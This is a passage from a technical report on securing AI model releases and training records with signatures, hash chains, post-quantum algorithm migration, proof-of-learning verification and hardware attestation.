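| Any program, with no timestamp | None | Reject, because nobody can tell when the signer made it |

The owner has to choose a date before the first misuse, and a complete audit log helps her find when that misuse happened. Microsoft would have struggled to choose a date because it did not know when Storm-0558 had obtained its key.

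Model developers can replace a signing key more easily than most software companies can. An OMS signature is in a separate file, so a developer can check old releases against a trusted record of their digests and sign the same manifests with a new key. Users then download a new signature file of a few kilobytes and keep the weights they have. The change was more disruptive for OpenAI's desktop apps. A workflow that signed its Mac software had downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a common JavaScript library. According to Adventures in Nodeland, a software developer's newsletter, OpenAI had to replace the signing certificates for three apps, including ChatGPT, and older versions of the apps were due to stop working.

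Revocation helps only after someone notices the misuse. According to Sophos, a security company, Microsoft revokes a certificate used to sign Windows drivers once somebody reports malware signed with it. The stolen NVIDIA certificates worked in the meantime partly because Windows was more lenient with older ones. ITPro explains that Windows requires a timestamp before it accepts an expired certificate issued after 29 July 2015, but has different rules for earlier certificates.

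The user's software also has to verify what it downloads. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 popular programs for installing software and found that only two verified the integrity of every package they downloaded. Model users may be in a worse position if they verify with a bare public key, as the OMS tools allow. A bare key has no certificate to revoke, so a developer who wants to withdraw the key must tell each user to stop trusting it.

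## When the signature algorithm itself weakens

A developer can keep her key in the best HSM on the market, require five officers to approve every signature, and still lose control of the key if somebody finds a way to compute it from the public key. That person can sign on his own computer, so the HSM's audit log has no record of his signatures, and users' software accepts them as hers.

A weakness in a signature algorithm affects every key of that type, whichever device made it. The ROCA flaw was narrower. It made it possible to compute private keys from public keys, but only for keys from one manufacturer's chips, so their owners could switch to sound keys of the same type.

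### Computing the key instead of stealing it

With RSA, the attacker has to factor n, as in the toy example with 33. With ECDSA, the private key is a number d and the public key is a point Q on an elliptic curve. The device computes Q by adding a fixed public point G to itself d times, using a shortcut that makes this fast. Nobody has published a fast way to compute d from Q on a well-chosen curve.

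The best published method resembles the search for a hash collision. The attacker picks random pairs of numbers (a, b), computes the point aG + bQ for each, and waits until two pairs give the same point. Since Q = dG, he can then solve for d:

a₁ + b₁d = a₂ + b₂d mod n, so d = (a₁ − a₂)(b₂ − b₁)⁻¹ mod n

Here n is the number of points. If n = 13 and d = 5, the pairs (2, 3) and (7, 2) give the same point, because 2 + 3·5 and 7 + 2·5 are both 17. The attacker sees only that the points match, but the formula gives him d = (−5)(−1)⁻¹ = 5. P-256 has about 2^256 points, so finding a match takes around 2^128 tries, which cryptographers call 128 bits of security.

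Some attacks forge signatures without recovering the key. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures under old 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

Once forgery is possible, old signatures lose their value too, as they do after a key is stolen, because someone who can compute P-256 private keys in 2030 can backdate signatures to 2026. An independent timestamp from 2026 would show which signature is genuine, but only if the timestamping authority used an algorithm that is still secure. A transparency log is less vulnerable because it relies on hashes. Anyone who saved its root digest in 2026 can still prove that an entry was in the log then.

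If the signature algorithm is broken, an attacker can recompute a Sigstore private key from the public key in the certificate, even though Sigstore discards each private key after use. The attacker would also have to forge the log's evidence of when the signature was made, so the algorithm behind the log's key matters more than the one behind the developer's key.

The HSM has the same problem internally. It checks new firmware with its vendor's public key, and its attestations also rely on the vendor's keys. An attacker who computed the vendor's private keys could sign false attestations or firmware that reveals the HSM's keys, though they would still need a way to install that firmware. The US National Security Agency (2026) warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be hard to update during a device's life. Buyers who ignore this may have to replace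 the hardware.

Signatures have one advantage over encryption. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once he can break the cipher, but a signature forged in 2030 cannot harm a company that verified its copy of the model in 2026 and kept it safe. The forgery endangers people who download or verify the model later.

### The findings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. An internal version of its Claude model found the results. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to solve problems such as finding unusually short distances in it. The signature method ML-DSA, one of the main replacements for RSA and ECDSA, relies on such problems being hard even for quantum computers. One paper describes a quantum attack, while the other three support the security of lattice cryptography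 (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

Anthropic had shown the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November. Their verdict, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), came out the same day as the papers. They found that, against today's standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible.

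The attack is important because, for a lattice built from a fixed number of components of size n, the number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n) instead of exponentially. When n doubles from 256 to 512, 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512, but n^(log₂ n) rises only from 2^64 to 2^81. These figures illustrate the growth but not the actual number of steps, because they leave out large factors in the exponent. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The improvement also does not apply directly to ML-DSA, which keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding components.

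CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon but cannot say whether it will ever become practical. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, at the highest security level each application can support. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry could introduce mistakes.

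Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the same move. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Eight large technology companies backed the call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the advisory with the lattice papers. That connection would be odd, because the NSA was urging people to adopt the standards those papers concern.

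In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each company, during tests of models it had not released, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the algorithms that keep the internet secure. These flaws have nothing to do with the lattice papers, leave NIST's post-quantum standards intact and pose no immediate danger to the public. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, but they have brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

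Many specialists think the affected algorithms include elliptic curves of about 256 bits. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred this from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for, which includes every ECDSA curve except P-384 and P-521. The advisory also allows 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for the root keys of certificate systems, and even 2,048-bit RSA where older systems need it.

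In *What do we do with keys?* (2026), Garrett argues that this exception is strange. P-256 is stronger than 2,048-bit RSA by the usual estimates, so if RSA at that size is tolerable, P-256 should be too. He allows for an innocent explanation, that the NSA may know of no software that handles P-256 but not P-384. The browser makers' behaviour is harder to explain. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities' keys on P-256.

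The size of any weakness is unknown. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) reports that there was no public paper on it as of 4 December. *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Cook, 2026) passes on a rumour that an n-bit curve gives n/3 bits of security instead of n/2. P-256 would then have about 85 bits of security, making it some seven trillion times easier to break than previously thought. P-384 would have 128 bits, the level previously credited to P-256. On 8 December, *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found an elliptic-curve weakness in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced it in November. This is a short article in a minor outlet, and it does not fit well with the companies' account of separate discoveries.

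None of this shows that anyone can forge a P-256 signature on a model today. But a developer about to create a key does not need to wait for proof, because the OMS tools already accept P-384 and choosing it has almost no downside.

The choice is harder for a developer whose hardware supports only P-256. Garrett considers a similar case with the TPM, a small security chip found in most PCs. He estimates that extracting a key from one costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the chip is still safer than a stronger key on disk. For model signing, I would accept this reasoning for a few months at most. An attacker could justify spending much more on a popular model's key than on one laptop's key, and the developer would get no warning when breaking P-256 became cheaper.

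### What could replace ECDSA

Valsorda's stopgaps would not survive a large quantum computer, which could factor RSA keys and compute elliptic-curve keys of any practical size. NIST has approved several signature methods that should. The table uses the sizes in its standards, in bytes:

| Method | Public key | Signature | What its security rests on | Must the signer keep track of past signatures? |
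|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | Elliptic curves | No |
| ML-DSA-44 (smallest) | 1,312 | 2,420 | Structured lattices | No |
| ML-DSA-87 (largest) | 2,592 | 4,627 | Structured lattices | No |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Hash functions | No |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | Hash functions | No |
| LMS, for up to 1,024 signatures | 56 | 1,452 | Hash functions | Yes |

These sizes are a nuisance for websites, because a browser receives several keys and signatures each time it opens a connection. A model developer can ignore them, since even the 29,792-byte signature adds only one part in 67 million to 2 TB of weights. Signing speed hardly matters either. SLH-DSA-128s needs about two million hash computations per signature, which may take an HSM several seconds, but hashing the weights takes minutes or hours.

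This makes SLH-DSA more attractive for models than for most other uses. Every model signature already depends on a hash function, and if someone could produce collisions at will, no signature algorithm would keep the scheme secure. SLH-DSA also relies on hash functions, so it adds no new kind of mathematics that could fail. ML-DSA adds structured lattices, in which Anthropic has just found an unexpected, though only theoretical, weakness.

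The main argument for ML-DSA is that more systems will probably support it. The NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules for national security systems require ML-DSA-87 for general use and exclude SLH-DSA, so a developer who sells to that market has little choice. Ryan reports that some systems have started to sign software with ML-DSA.

ML-DSA also changes what the HSM receives. Standard ML-DSA takes the whole message and hashes it together with a digest of the public key. CNSA 2.0 forbids the variant for messages that software has already hashed. The developer can instead send the HSM the full 25 kB statement that contains the manifest.

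### Signatures that use up their keys

LMS has a shorter signature than ML-DSA, and its security depends only on hash functions. But the device must never use the same part of the key twice.

In a simplified hash-based signature scheme, the signer prepares to sign a four-bit digest by picking two secret random numbers for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishing the hashes of all eight. To sign 0110, she reveals the first bit's number for 0, the second and third bits' numbers for 1, and the fourth bit's number for 0. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes. A forger would have to invert the hash function to find the unrevealed numbers.

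If she later signs 1010 with the same numbers, both secret numbers for each of the first two places are public. A forger can then sign 0010 and 1110, which she never signed. With 256-bit digests, two signatures leave about 128 places where the forger has only one of the two numbers. After four signatures there are about 32 such places, and he can find a file whose digest he can sign by trying around four billion variants. LMS uses a more compact design, in which each reuse helps a forger more.

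Each one-time key can sign only once, so LMS prepares many and joins their public halves in a Merkle tree, whose root serves as the public key. With 1,024 one-time keys, the tree has ten levels, and each signature contains 34 hash values from the one-time key, a random value, and ten digests that lead up to the root. These 45 values of 32 bytes each take up 1,440 bytes, and labels add another 12. At three signatures a month, the 1,024 keys would last 28 years.

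The device has to record that it has used a one-time key before it releases the signature. Otherwise, a power cut between the two steps could make it reuse the key. Copies are more dangerous. An HSM restored from last month's backup has no record of the keys it has used since then, and two cloned HSMs will both start with the same unused key.

For this reason, NIST's *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (SP 800-208, 2020) requires the signer to generate and use the keys in a certified hardware module that does not export them. This includes encrypted export, so the developer cannot use the vendor backup and cloning methods described earlier. The key is therefore non-exportable, but the developer loses it if the device breaks.

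NIST describes a way around this that uses trees in several devices. One HSM holds a top tree, whose one-time keys sign the roots of separate trees in two other HSMs. Users need only the top tree's public key. If one of the lower HSMs fails, the developer signs with the other. She needs the top HSM only to add a new lower tree, so she should prepare enough of these while the top HSM still works.

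SLH-DSA removes the need to track used keys. Its tree has so many keys that the signer can pick one almost at random for each signature, and each key can safely be used a few times. This design makes signatures several times longer, but the extra kilobytes are well worth it for a developer with no experience of tracking one-time keys.

### Moving to a new algorithm

An HSM cannot convert an ECDSA key into an ML-DSA key, so the developer has to generate a new key pair and get the public key to her users. The protective attributes in the template stay the same, apart from the permitted signature method. Her HSM's firmware and its vendor's library must support the post-quantum methods, which OASIS added in version 3.2 of PKCS #11. That version also has validation objects that let software read a device's certification, and a function that checks whether the certification covered an operation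 in the current session.

This check is useful during a migration because certification is slow, and a vendor may add ML-DSA in new firmware long before that firmware gets a FIPS 140 certificate. A customer who requires certified hardware should look for ML-DSA on the certificate itself. New purchases for US national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to Otto. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) gives other federal agencies until the end of 2030.

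The signing software lags behind the hardware interface. As of May 2026, none of the OMS programs described earlier accepted a post-quantum key. Until they do, a developer can use her own tool to sign the manifest a second time with a post-quantum key and publish that signature in a separate file beside model.sig. Few users will check the second signature at first, but it will be available when the original algorithm weakens.

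Two signatures are as secure as the stronger algorithm only if the verifying software requires both. Software that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker algorithm, because a forger who can break P-256 can attach a false P-256 signature and leave out the ML-DSA one. CIRG recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and P-384 with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA would do that.

The migration is therefore complete only when users stop accepting the old key. Valsorda makes the same point about authentication in general, which is secure only after the last vulnerable root key is gone. Google can enforce this in Chrome, where visitors to a site that depends on a P-256 authority will get a full-page warning. Model users have no equivalent of Chrome, so each company has to remove the old key from its own settings.

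Old releases also need new signatures. The developer can sign her old manifests again, as she would after a theft, because the SHA-256 digests in them are still sound. If she signed whatever verifies under the old key, instead of the manifests in her own records, she might give a forgery a much stronger signature.

Some developers will have closed down or lost interest by then. A hub such as Hugging Face could protect their signatures without their help by hashing every signature file it hosts into one Merkle tree and getting a post-quantum timestamp on the root. Users could then show that a signature existed before the timestamp. The hub has to do this before anyone can forge the old signatures. Nobody outside a few companies and governments knows how close that is, so it would be wise to do it now.

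## Signing the record of a training run

A developer who renews the signatures on old models still vouches only for the finished files. To commit to an account of how a model was trained, she has to write that account during the run and sign it.

### What to write down

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list claims about training that a developer could record and tie to a model's digest. They include the data, the code, the software environment and the settings. Someone who wants to repeat part of the run also needs the order of the data and some checkpoints:

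| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A digest of each file, and the rules for sampling | Fixes which data the developer says she used |
| Sampling order | Which examples went into each batch, the group used in one step | The same data in another order gives different weights |
| Code | The commit, an identifier for one exact version of the program | Small changes in code can change the whole run |
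| Environment | Digest of the container image, library versions, chip type and driver | These slightly alter the arithmetic |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, choice of optimizer | A checker cannot repeat a step without them |
| Seeds | Starting values of the random-number generators | Fix the initial weights and later random choices |
| Checkpoints | Digests of the weights and the optimizer's state, at intervals | Let a checker start from the middle |
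| Times | Start, end and time of each checkpoint | Allow comparison with other logs |

The optimizer, the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight, usually keeps running averages of earlier steps. A checker would need these averages as well as the weights to continue the run exactly.

Most of this takes little space. Digests of 100 million documents would fill 3.2 GB, but the developer can combine them in a Merkle tree and put only the 32-byte root in the record. Storing the checkpoints is expensive. For the 2 TB model in the earlier example, 1,000 checkpoints would fill 2 petabytes, not counting the optimizer's state. The record needs only their digests, but if the developer deletes a checkpoint, nobody can repeat the training that followed it.

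### Chaining the entries

The developer could sign each entry separately, but then she could later drop one without leaving a gap. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous result in each new one:

h_t = H(h_{t−1} || entry_t)

The two bars mean that the program joins the pieces before hashing them. The latest value, called the head, depends on every entry so far and on their order, so an HSM needs to sign only the head.

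In a toy version, each entry is the number of the data file used that day, the chain starts at 0, and the "hash function" adds the entry to the previous value, squares the sum and takes the remainder after dividing by 101. (A real hash function is much harder to cheat.) Over three days the run uses files 12, 30 and 50:

h₁ = (0 + 12)² mod 101 = 43

h₂ = (43 + 30)² mod 101 = 77

h₃ = (77 + 50)² mod 101 = 70

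The HSM signs 70, and the developer sends the signed head to an outside auditor. A year later file 30 turns out to contain pirated novels, and somebody changes the second entry to 31. The chain now runs 43, 22, 33. The auditor recomputes it, gets 33 instead of 70, and knows someone has altered the record.

Suppose that the training program read file 30 on the second day but wrote 31 in the log at the time. The chain runs 43, 22, 33 from the beginning. The HSM signs 33, the auditor receives 33, and the record will always pass this check. The signature proves who recorded the entries and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they were true.

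Even the first case depends on the auditor having the old head. Otherwise the developer, who controls the key, could have the HSM sign 33 and destroy every copy of the signed 70.

An intruder on the logging server can rewrite anything recorded since the last signed head, so hourly signing limits him to an hour's entries. A 90-day run signed hourly needs 2,160 signatures. The LMS key described earlier, which can produce only 1,024, would run out after about 43 days. No officer will approve 2,160 signatures by hand, so the record should have its own key, separate from the one that signs releases.

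### Who observed the run

Usually the program that trains the model also writes the log, and the developer controls both. One remedy is to have somebody else run the training.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues at Ghent University and the research centre imec built a platform that signs the record of a training run, described in *AIBoMGen* (January 2026). The name comes from "AI bill of materials", an inventory of everything that went into a model. A user submits a starting model, a dataset and settings through a restricted interface and has no other access to the machines. The platform acts as a neutral observer, and outsiders trust its signature instead of the user's.

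A worker process runs the training job, and the user cannot skip any of its steps. The worker takes the job from a queue, downloads the input files and trains the model inside an isolated container. It also records the settings, the software environment and the use of computing resources. When the training ends, it hashes the input and output files and lists the digests in a signed in-toto statement. Finally, it writes and signs the bill of materials, uploads everything to storage and reports that the job is done.

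Anyone with the platform's public key can check the result. They can upload the bill of materials to verify its signature, or upload a single file to compare its digest with the recorded one. The platform can also recheck every file in its own storage, which detects any change made to a dataset, model, log or table of results after the worker hashed it. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that the platform detects such changes reliably, which follows from the properties of hashes and signatures. They support this by discussing each threat in turn and give no measured detection rates.

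Generating the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. This overhead was about 3% of the training time for the shortest job and 0.2% for the longest. The test used small models on one computer with a consumer graphics card, so it gives little idea of the overhead for a model whose weights alone take minutes or hours to hash.

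To stay neutral, the platform does not let users run their own code, which might falsify the record. It accepts only workflows vetted in advance, which so far means classification and regression on tables and images with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. A company developing a large language model could hardly work this way because it changes its training code constantly, but a hospital that fine-tunes a standard model might be able to.

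Some attacks remain possible even with approved workflows. The platform checks that a dataset has the right structure, but it accepts poisoned data that is well formed. A user who broke out of the container could interfere with the worker. At present one key pair signs everything, so anyone who stole the private key could forge a record for any job. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping such keys in HSMs and replacing them regularly.

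They also suggest that each organisation might later control its own signing key, perhaps in its own HSM. Unless the platform also signs, this would weaken the scheme, because a developer could again sign a false record by herself. Other projects, including Atlas, Laminator and AICert, make hardware part of the observer.

A training record is useful only if somebody acts on it. In March 2026 Tan and colleagues at the University of Glasgow proposed an "admission gate" that checks each model before a company trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and training records, and scans for malicious code. It can also use findings from tools that monitor programs as they run, if the company has them. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model.

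In their example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and reports what is missing to the team. If the model makes unexpected network connections when tested in an isolated environment, the gate blocks it.

Tan and colleagues have no results yet. They plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious models from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. They will count how often these trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on this measure, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless models is just as important. They acknowledge that static scanning cannot fully detect subtle backdoors.

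### Repeating part of the training

Someone who did not observe a training run can still test its record by repeating some of the steps. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) introduced this approach, partly to settle disputes over who had trained a stolen model. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, the order of the data and hashes of the data. She signs this record and can have it timestamped.

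To check a stretch of training, the verifier loads the saved weights W_t and trains for k steps on the recorded batches. He gets weights W′_{t+k}, compares them with the trainer's next checkpoint and accepts the stretch if

distance(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because different GPUs rarely produce identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition matters. With three digits of precision, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A GPU divides long sums among many small processors, and different types of GPU divide them differently. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences grow.

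A forger can exploit the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first successful attack, by Zhang and colleagues, worked only if the verifier used loose settings. Fang's team, which included several of the original inventors, then found forgeries that took much less computation and worked across different settings. One weakness was that the verifier saved time by repeating only the largest updates, so a forger could influence which steps were checked. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness as an unsolved problem.

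In these attacks, a thief tries to pass as the trainer. A developer who trained the model but lies about how she did it is harder to catch, because she knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on faking one than the original run cost. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for this case in which the chips themselves monitor the training.

At random moments, each chip's built-in software takes a snapshot by hashing the part of the model's weights in its memory, then stores or signs the hash. The random timing stops the developer from loading other weights just before a snapshot. The developer must later produce a training record that leads to weights with the same hash. Inspectors examine a sample of chips for tampering, and a register of chip owners helps them notice missing chips. Assuming one snapshot per chip every ten days, Shavit estimated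 that inspecting 771 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations.

Shavit presented this as a design with several unsolved problems. One was finding a reliable way to test training records. Another was that nobody had a straightforward way for a chip to distinguish training from the other work such chips do, such as climate modelling.

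Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed what they call proof-of-training-data. The developer computes the seed for the run from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁) || H(d₂) || … || H(d_n) || r)

Here d₁ to d_n are the pieces of data, and r is a random number that lets her try several runs on the same data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of one document changes both. This defeats forgers who craft data to push the weights in a chosen direction. They need to know what the weights will be when the model reaches that data, but they cannot find out until they have fixed all the data.

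Choi and colleagues also found that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. They measure this as

memorisation of d = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. Memorisation usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fades. If a developer invents a checkpoint, the peak is missing. In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this exposed a record that joined two separate runs and another with made-up checkpoints. It also helped to detect when the developer had skipped some of the data she listed. Looking at 1% of the data was enough, and the new tests would cost about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

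Undisclosed extra data is harder to find, because the verifier cannot test for memorisation of a document he does not know about. He can find it by repeating the right stretch of training. In one test the developer secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one stretch, and the weights from repeating that stretch differed noticeably from the developer's. But Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places, so they could not detect a few copyrighted books or a backdoor planted this way. The seed also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data does not exist when the run begins.

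### Newer ways to check

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes with extra digits and rounds after each operation. When a result is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, she logs her choice, and the auditor's program copies it. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights, so the auditor could compare hashes. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first step where the trainer's and auditor's results disagree, which takes at most 15 comparisons for 18,000 steps.

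The auditor has to repeat the entire run, though, and the trainer must store about 20 MB of rounding choices per step even for a small GPT-2. Almost all of this storage is wasted, since the auditor needed to correct only about 20 results per step.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, kept a tolerance but applied it to gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. They first measured how much gradients differ between GPUs in honest runs. A company that trains a model for a customer commits its checkpoints, and a committee then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training run. None of the attacks Su and colleagues tried succeeded, including one designed around the known tolerance. They did not consider attacks on the optimizer's stored state.

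Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, calculated how many stretches a verifier should repeat. If a fraction s of the run is invented and he checks k stretches at random, he catches the forgery with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

If a tenth of the run is invented, 44 checks give a 99% chance of catching it, but if only a hundredth is invented, the same chance requires 459 checks. The researchers also tried to detect false runs without repeating any of the training, by looking for odd statistics in the gradients. This caught runs in which someone had reversed enough of the gradients, but invented runs that reused genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones.

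*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a scheme that records every training step in a signed hash chain. Each entry contains a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. The "after" fingerprints in one entry must match the "before" fingerprints in the next. A program on the trainer's own machine repeats about 1% of the steps and adds the results to the chain. A single false step has about a 1% chance of being repeated, but if 500 steps are false, the chance that at least one is repeated is over 99%.

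The outsider only has to read the finished chain, which takes much less computation than retraining. But he must assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter the checking program. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program's code to protect it. Moving the signing key to an HSM would not remove this assumption.

| Scheme | Largest model tested | Cost | Whom or what the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
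| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | 20–40% more training time, plus a full repeat | At least one honest auditor |
| Su and colleagues | A Qwen3 language model | 14.3% more computation | A majority of the committee |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time | The checking program on the trainer's machine |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining, mostly for the verifier's own comparison run | The verifier |

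A trillion-parameter model is about 500 times as large as the largest model Liu and Sharma tested, so the overhead at that scale is uncertain. Cryptographic proofs of correct training would require less trust, but they have been slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. A verifier who repeats training steps usually needs the weights and the data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster of computers that both sides trust.

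### What a dated commitment adds

Random checks work only if the developer commits to her record before she learns which parts of the run the verifier will check. Otherwise, she could train those parts honestly and invent the rest. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the developer publish a Merkle root of her checkpoints after each pass through the data. A number that nobody knew beforehand, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which parts the verifier checks. The developer can delete the other checkpoints, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests.

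A signed and independently timestamped head has a similar effect on disputes nobody foresaw. Suppose a publisher sues the developer two years after a run. She can refuse to open her record, but she cannot write a new one that leaves out the publisher's books and pass it off as the original. She could have falsified the record from the start, but she would have had to do so before she knew who would ask about it, and the false record would have to fit the checkpoints, the purchase records and what her former employees remember.

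A dishonest developer might keep two chains, one true and one false, and later show whichever is more convenient. To prevent this, developers should have to publish each signed head in a transparency log, with an identifier for the run. Two heads for the same hour of the same run would then reveal the deception.

The outside timestamp and the log provide most of the protection against the developer, and the HSM adds little. The HSM is more useful against an employee who wants to hide a mistake, such as accidentally training on customer data. He can edit the log file, but he cannot sign a new head without access to the HSM. If he has access, the HSM's audit log should show an extra signature.

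### Runs and data outside the record

A chain can show that an entry is missing, but not that a developer did a second run without recording it. Shavit encouraged companies to publish hashed records of their large training runs, but noted that this would not prove there were no others. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately leave exploratory runs unrecorded, because researchers rarely know the right settings until they have tried several. A developer could therefore train twenty models and record only the one whose history looks best.

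A book's absence from the list of training data is weak evidence that the model never saw it, because a copy with one extra space has a different digest. If the list includes machine-written text, the digest does not show which model wrote it. A fine-tuned model also inherits whatever the downloaded model learned from earlier data, which even a perfect fine-tuning record does not list.

When a model is trained from an existing one, Jia and colleagues also require a record for that earlier model, and so on back to random weights. For OpenAI's Privacy Filter, the records would have to go back through the converted checkpoint to the start of the text-generating model's training. Many developers build on models whose makers have published no such record, so they could not complete the chain of records.

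The developer can also change the weights after the record ends. To rule this out, a customer would compare the digest of the last checkpoint with the digests in the signed release manifest. If the developer converted or quantized the weights in between, she needs to record that step too.

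## Attestation by the hardware that runs the model or the training

An HSM that signs a training record receives only a digest from a server, so it cannot check that the server trained anything. The processor that does the training is better placed to attest to it, because every example and weight passes through it. Some processors can now sign statements about the software they are running, and researchers have started to use these statements as evidence about models.

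A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that prevents the machine's operating system and administrator from reading or changing the memory of the code running inside it, and can attest to what that code is. Intel's older TEE, SGX, isolates a single program, known as an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, so developers can use ordinary software without rewriting it. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a protected mode that works with TDX and SEV-SNP.

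A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the PC security chip mentioned earlier, records which software the machine starts but does not run the computation itself. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and the TPM adds the hash to one of its registers through a hash chain like the one for training records. Software can extend a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The TPM signs the registers on request.

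| Device | What it receives | What its signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| HSM | A digest | Someone with access to the key asked for a signature on this digest |
| TPM | Hashes of the software, in the order it started | This machine started this software |
| TEE | The program and its data | A genuine chip was running this program, which put these bytes in its report |

### One attestation, step by step

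An auditor may want evidence that a developer fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the attestation exchange for a virtual machine on Intel TDX with an H100 attached.

1. The developer's server starts a virtual machine from a disk image, and the processor hashes the image as it loads. She could load an image with a backdoor, but its hash would be different.
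2. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a session key, so the operator cannot swap in another GPU later. The GPU also supplies signed evidence of its firmware and settings.
3. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number that he has not used before.
4. The program in the virtual machine reads the model, the data and the settings into protected memory and hashes them. It then does the fine-tuning and hashes the new weights.
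5. The program puts the name of the operation, the nonce and the hashes in a free field of the report. On Intel's chips this field has room for only 64 bytes, so a program with more to report puts in a hash of the whole list.
6. The processor adds the hash of the image and protects the report with a secret key that software cannot reach. A small program from Intel, the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs it with the machine's attestation key. Engineers call the result a quote.
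7. The auditor follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to Intel's root key and verifies the signature. He checks the nonce, and compares the hash of the image and the GPU's evidence with the values he expects.

In simplified form, the chip produces

report data = H(operation || nonce || H(inputs) || H(outputs))

quote = sign(attestation key, H(image) || report data)

Without the nonce, the developer could reply with a quote from an earlier run. A customer who downloads the model a year later has less need for their own nonce, because the digest of the weights already ties the quote to the model.

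The comparison with expected values takes the most work. If the image's source code is public and always builds to the same bytes, the auditor can build the image and hash it. Otherwise he relies on someone who has inspected it. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) gives its verifying program a list of known enclaves and the claims each may issue, so an enclave approved for measuring accuracy cannot issue a claim about training.

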